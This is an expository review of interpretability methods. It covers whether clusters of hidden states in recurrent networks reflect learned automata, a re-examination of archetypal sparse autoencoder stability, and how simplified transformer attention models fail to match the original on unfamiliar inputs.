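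One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the interval contains the number. Each step doubles the distance between nearby numbers, so a cluster of width 0.001 covers the whole interval after ten steps. By then, the original cluster no longer helps predict the output. Clusters a thousand times narrower would delay this by only ten steps. The rule is deterministic, but an automaton extracted from it would seem to move at random, because the same cluster can lead to different clusters.

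Kolen found the same behaviour in a network of three neurons that receives no input. Its output is A when the first neuron's activation is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all gave the same output. After 17 steps, some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region the network visits. The example shows that clustering can fail in this way, but not that training often produces such networks.

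Kolen's other argument is that a system's apparent complexity can depend on how an observer divides its states into coarse categories. Suppose an observer checks a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Wheels of different speeds produce runs of every length. No finite automaton can check that two runs of unlimited length match, so describing these records takes a more powerful context-free grammar. If the observer adds a third region, each turn gives three matching runs, and even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the wheels are the same.

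This argument is weaker against a description of one particular network. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces only a few distinct pairs or triples of runs, and a finite automaton can list them. The change in complexity appears only for a collection of wheels. The example is still a good reason to check whether an extracted automaton changes when the analyst changes the number of clusters.

### Clusters in untrained networks

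A year later, Kolen questioned whether the clusters came from training. Earlier researchers had trained networks to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists use in learning experiments. They found that the hidden states formed clusters, which they attributed to training. But their own diagram of an untrained network already showed clusters based on the most recent letter.

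Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, ran a two-neuron network with random weights on all Reber strings of up to eight letters. The hidden states grouped by the last two letters of the string. In the Reber grammar, those two letters always determine the automaton's state, so the clusters matched the automaton's states even though the network was untrained. A second type of recurrent network gave similar results.

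This happens because such networks usually shrink distances between hidden states. If a network replaces a hidden state x between 0 and 1 with x/3 after reading "a" and with x/3 + 2/3 after reading "b", then every string ending in "a" leads to a state between 0 and 1/3, and every string ending in "b" leads to one between 2/3 and 1, so the middle third is empty. The second-to-last letter divides each group again, which gives four groups of width 1/9.

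The untrained network's clusters have real gaps between them and reappear in every new sample of strings. They also help predict the next letter when it depends on the last few. A network that has learned nothing can therefore pass tests for gaps, stability and agreement with a known automaton. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one exposes this problem.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the general case. Suppose that every symbol shrinks the distance between any two hidden states by at least a factor C < 1. Two strings that share their last n symbols then lead to hidden states no further apart than

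Cⁿ × (the largest distance between any two states).

Recurrent networks usually start training with small weights, which satisfy this condition. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén add in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* that longer shared endings produce tighter clusters.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková disagreed with Kolen about what follows from this. They argued that the clusters in an untrained network are meaningful because each one represents a recent history that is useful for prediction. To measure how useful, they grouped a network's hidden states with k-means, counted which symbols followed each cluster, and used the counts to predict new data. They did this before and after training and averaged the results over ten runs.

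One dataset contained changes in a laser's brightness, reduced to four symbols. The other contained nested strings such as 1243, in which the second half mirrors the first, with 3 in place of 1 and 4 in place of 2. The table gives the prediction error, which is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for guessing evenly among the four symbols. The last column gives the error of a statistical model that uses only recent symbols.

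| Data | Clusters before training | Clusters after training | Recent symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Nested strings | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

On the laser data, clusters from untrained networks gave 97% of the improvement over guessing that clusters from trained networks gave. On the nested strings they gave 65%, and training brought the error close to the lowest possible value of about 0.48. Training mattered more there because the second half of a nested string can depend on symbols from much earlier. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend untrained networks as a null baseline.

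The baseline is most informative when recent symbols do not determine the correct state, as in an automaton that checks for an even number of a's. Two strings can share their last ten letters and still differ in whether their number of a's is even, yet a network that shrinks all distances gives them nearly the same hidden state. If clusters in a trained network separate even from odd, the network must have learned that distinction.

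### Recurrent networks that do behave like automata

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that a recurrent network that robustly works like an automaton must keep its hidden states in separate regions. Casey also concluded that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations, but the proof of this corollary contained an error, which Casey addressed in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. The result about separate regions is compatible with Kolen's examples, because networks that magnify tiny differences are not robust.

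Researchers can also train networks to form such regions. Das and Mozer made clustering part of the network's training in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) instead added noise to the neurons' inputs during training. A neuron resists noise best when its output is near its maximum or minimum, so the active neurons became almost binary and the hidden states formed compact clusters.

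Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained small networks on nine sets of strings and on addition in two number bases. In each case, every cluster led to a single next cluster for a given input symbol. One network had eight clusters, and merging those with the same future behaviour gave the five states of the smallest automaton for that task.

They then tested the sensitivity objection directly by pushing hidden states out of their clusters with random noise. The states returned to the centre of the correct cluster within a few steps, whereas small differences grew in Kolen's network. The noise-trained networks also stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million symbols after training on strings of at most 100.

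An untrained network that shrinks all distances also recovers from noise, so recovery would not be enough evidence on its own. But such a network forgets its early inputs. On one task, recognising strings that start with "b" and end with "a", the trained networks remembered the first letter for a million steps, so they must have had several separate regions that each pulled nearby states back.

The noise was meant to encourage clusters, so these results do not show that ordinary training produces an automaton. Muškardin and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on that question. They successfully used clustering to find groups of similar hidden states in well-trained networks.

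Random networks also have clusters, which overturned the claim that clusters in networks trained on the Reber grammar were evidence of learning. The broader claim that recurrent networks work like automata has been narrowed. It holds for networks whose states return to the right cluster after a disturbance and whose clusters carry information that an untrained network would lose.

### The stability of archetypal SAEs

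SAE features often fail to return when the SAE is retrained, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a remedy for vision models. They first grouped the model's activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means. Each feature's direction then had to stay close to a weighted average of the cluster centres:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + λᵢ.

The c's are fixed cluster centres. The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1 for each feature. The correction λᵢ lets the direction move a limited distance from the average. Training adjusts only the weights and corrections, so no feature can point in a direction unrelated to the data.

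On the image model DINOv2, matched one-to-one, features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927 for archetypal SAEs and 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Both types explained about 89% of the variance. Fel and colleagues concluded that tying features to the data made them stable.

The archetypal SAE experiments did not test whether the stability came from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts exactly at the cluster centre with the same number. All archetypal runs used the same centres, so their feature directions were identical before training. The TopK SAEs used for comparison had different random starts.

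Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separated the two explanations by giving a standard TopK SAE the same starting directions as the archetypal one. They did this for DINOv2 and for one layer of the language model Pythia-160m. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine of matched features, so 0 means the two runs learned identical directions.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
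|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Standard, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The standard SAE with a shared start was the most stable in both models. The archetypal constraint made the runs less alike and worsened reconstruction, especially on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung also removed the constraint from the archetypal SAE and got exactly the same distances as for the standard SAE with a shared start. The two are the same model without the constraint, so this match is not separate confirmation.

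They then gave both types random starts on Pythia and tracked the distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. If the constraint guided features towards a common solution, archetypal runs should have converged faster. The archetypal runs started about 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while standard runs had reached about 0.17. Both types had trained on relatively little data by then, so the archetypal runs might catch up later, but this experiment gives no evidence that the constraint helps.

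Brzozowski and Chung call this kind of convergence "stabilization" and distinguish it from agreement at the end of training. Two runs that start in the same place can agree at the end simply because neither moved far. Such agreement helps a team that wants to work from the same list of features, but it is little evidence that the network uses those features.

A fair test of the whole method would also repeat the k-means step with a new seed. If k-means returned nearly the same centres each time, the stability gained by starting from them would be legitimate, but that seems unlikely with thousands of clusters. The experiment with random starts did not test this, because its archetypal runs still shared one set of centres.

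### A bias from activations that are not centred

Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the cosine itself. Activations often have an average far from zero. If every cluster centre is the sum of this average μ and a part u of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to μ and to each other and equally long, the cosine between any two centres is

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖u‖²).

On uncentred data, unrelated centres look similar because they share the mean μ. Subtracting it reduced the average cosine between centres from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia and from 0.298 to about zero on DINOv2. Any SAE whose features stay near the centres therefore gets a higher stability score on uncentred data, even if its features do not match well.

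Fel and colleagues reported standardising their activations, which would remove this bias, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It is therefore unclear how much the bias affected the published scores. The bias does not affect the comparison of starting points, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in those experiments.

### What remains of the archetypal results

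The re-examination was much smaller than the original study. Its DINOv2 experiment used only pictures of rabbits, while Fel and colleagues used about 1.28 million images from all ImageNet classes. The original scores correspond to distances of 0.458 for TopK and 0.073 for archetypal SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung found a similar distance for TopK (0.433) but a much larger one for archetypal SAEs (0.243). So they did not fully reproduce the effect they were explaining, and the archetypal constraint might work better with more data or other settings.

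Even so, the original experiment cannot support its explanation, because the archetypal SAEs had a shared start and the standard ones did not. At the scale tested so far, the shared start produces the stability and the constraint reduces it, which reverses the original conclusion.

Other advantages that Fel and colleagues reported still stand. In one test, they combined four objects from a known set into each image and checked whether single features could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs with the correction term were right 94% of the time on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. The difference is larger than it looks because, if the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. Archetypal features also aligned better with the directions that image classifiers use to recognise classes.

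Brzozowski and Chung did not re-examine these results. Starting from cluster centres might also explain them, and training a standard SAE from the same centres would test this.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network replaces each hidden state with its cluster. Researchers simplify transformers in a similar way and then study the simplified model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new kinds of input.

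Friedman and colleagues studied attention heads. At each position in a text, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. It compares the query with the keys of earlier positions and takes most of its information from the best matches. The researchers ran k-means on the queries and keys from 1,000 training texts, then replaced each query and key with its nearest cluster centre. In a separate test, they skipped the clustering and reduced the original vectors to the few directions that best preserved the data.

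Their first model was a two-layer transformer trained on nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. With 16 clusters each for queries and keys, most clusters corresponded to particular nesting levels, and queries tended to match keys at the same level. This suggests that the model finds the right bracket by its depth.

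The simplified models behaved much like the original on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. Even when queries and keys kept only 4 of their 32 dimensions, the predictions agreed almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made different predictions. Clustering produced a similar gap, although Friedman and colleagues present those results only in charts.

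Simplified models often attended to a bracket an even number of places away from the right one. These errors suggest that the simplification kept the difference between odd and even levels of nesting but blurred the exact level. The remaining information was enough for familiar patterns but not for new ones.

The original model was right about 75% of the time on strings nested more than ten levels deep. A simplified version with eight dimensions did worse, particularly at levels 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend only to its best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on these deep strings.

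Four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap. Reducing the queries and keys of one head from 64 to 16 dimensions had an especially large effect on predicting words that had appeared earlier in the code. Among the characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model made the same prediction for 75% in Java and as few as 61% in other programming languages. This head seems to copy repeated words, which requires finding one exact place in the text. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

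Java code with deeper nesting caused no gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. On a task that translates instructions into commands, instructions that used a familiar verb in new combinations caused no visible gap. Longer commands caused a small one, both with clustering and with fewer dimensions.

Friedman and colleagues tested a common practice rather than one particular finding, and their results narrow what that practice can show. A clustering that accurately describes a model on the kind of data used to make it may not hold for other data. Testing it on new prompts from the same source would not reveal this problem.

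Including more varied inputs when forming the clusters may partly fix the problem. If the data contain only ten levels of nesting, for example, no cluster centre represents level 12, so a query from that level is assigned the centre of some other group. But more variety may not be enough, because both methods preserve large differences between activations best, and a small difference can be unimportant on familiar inputs but essential on new ones.
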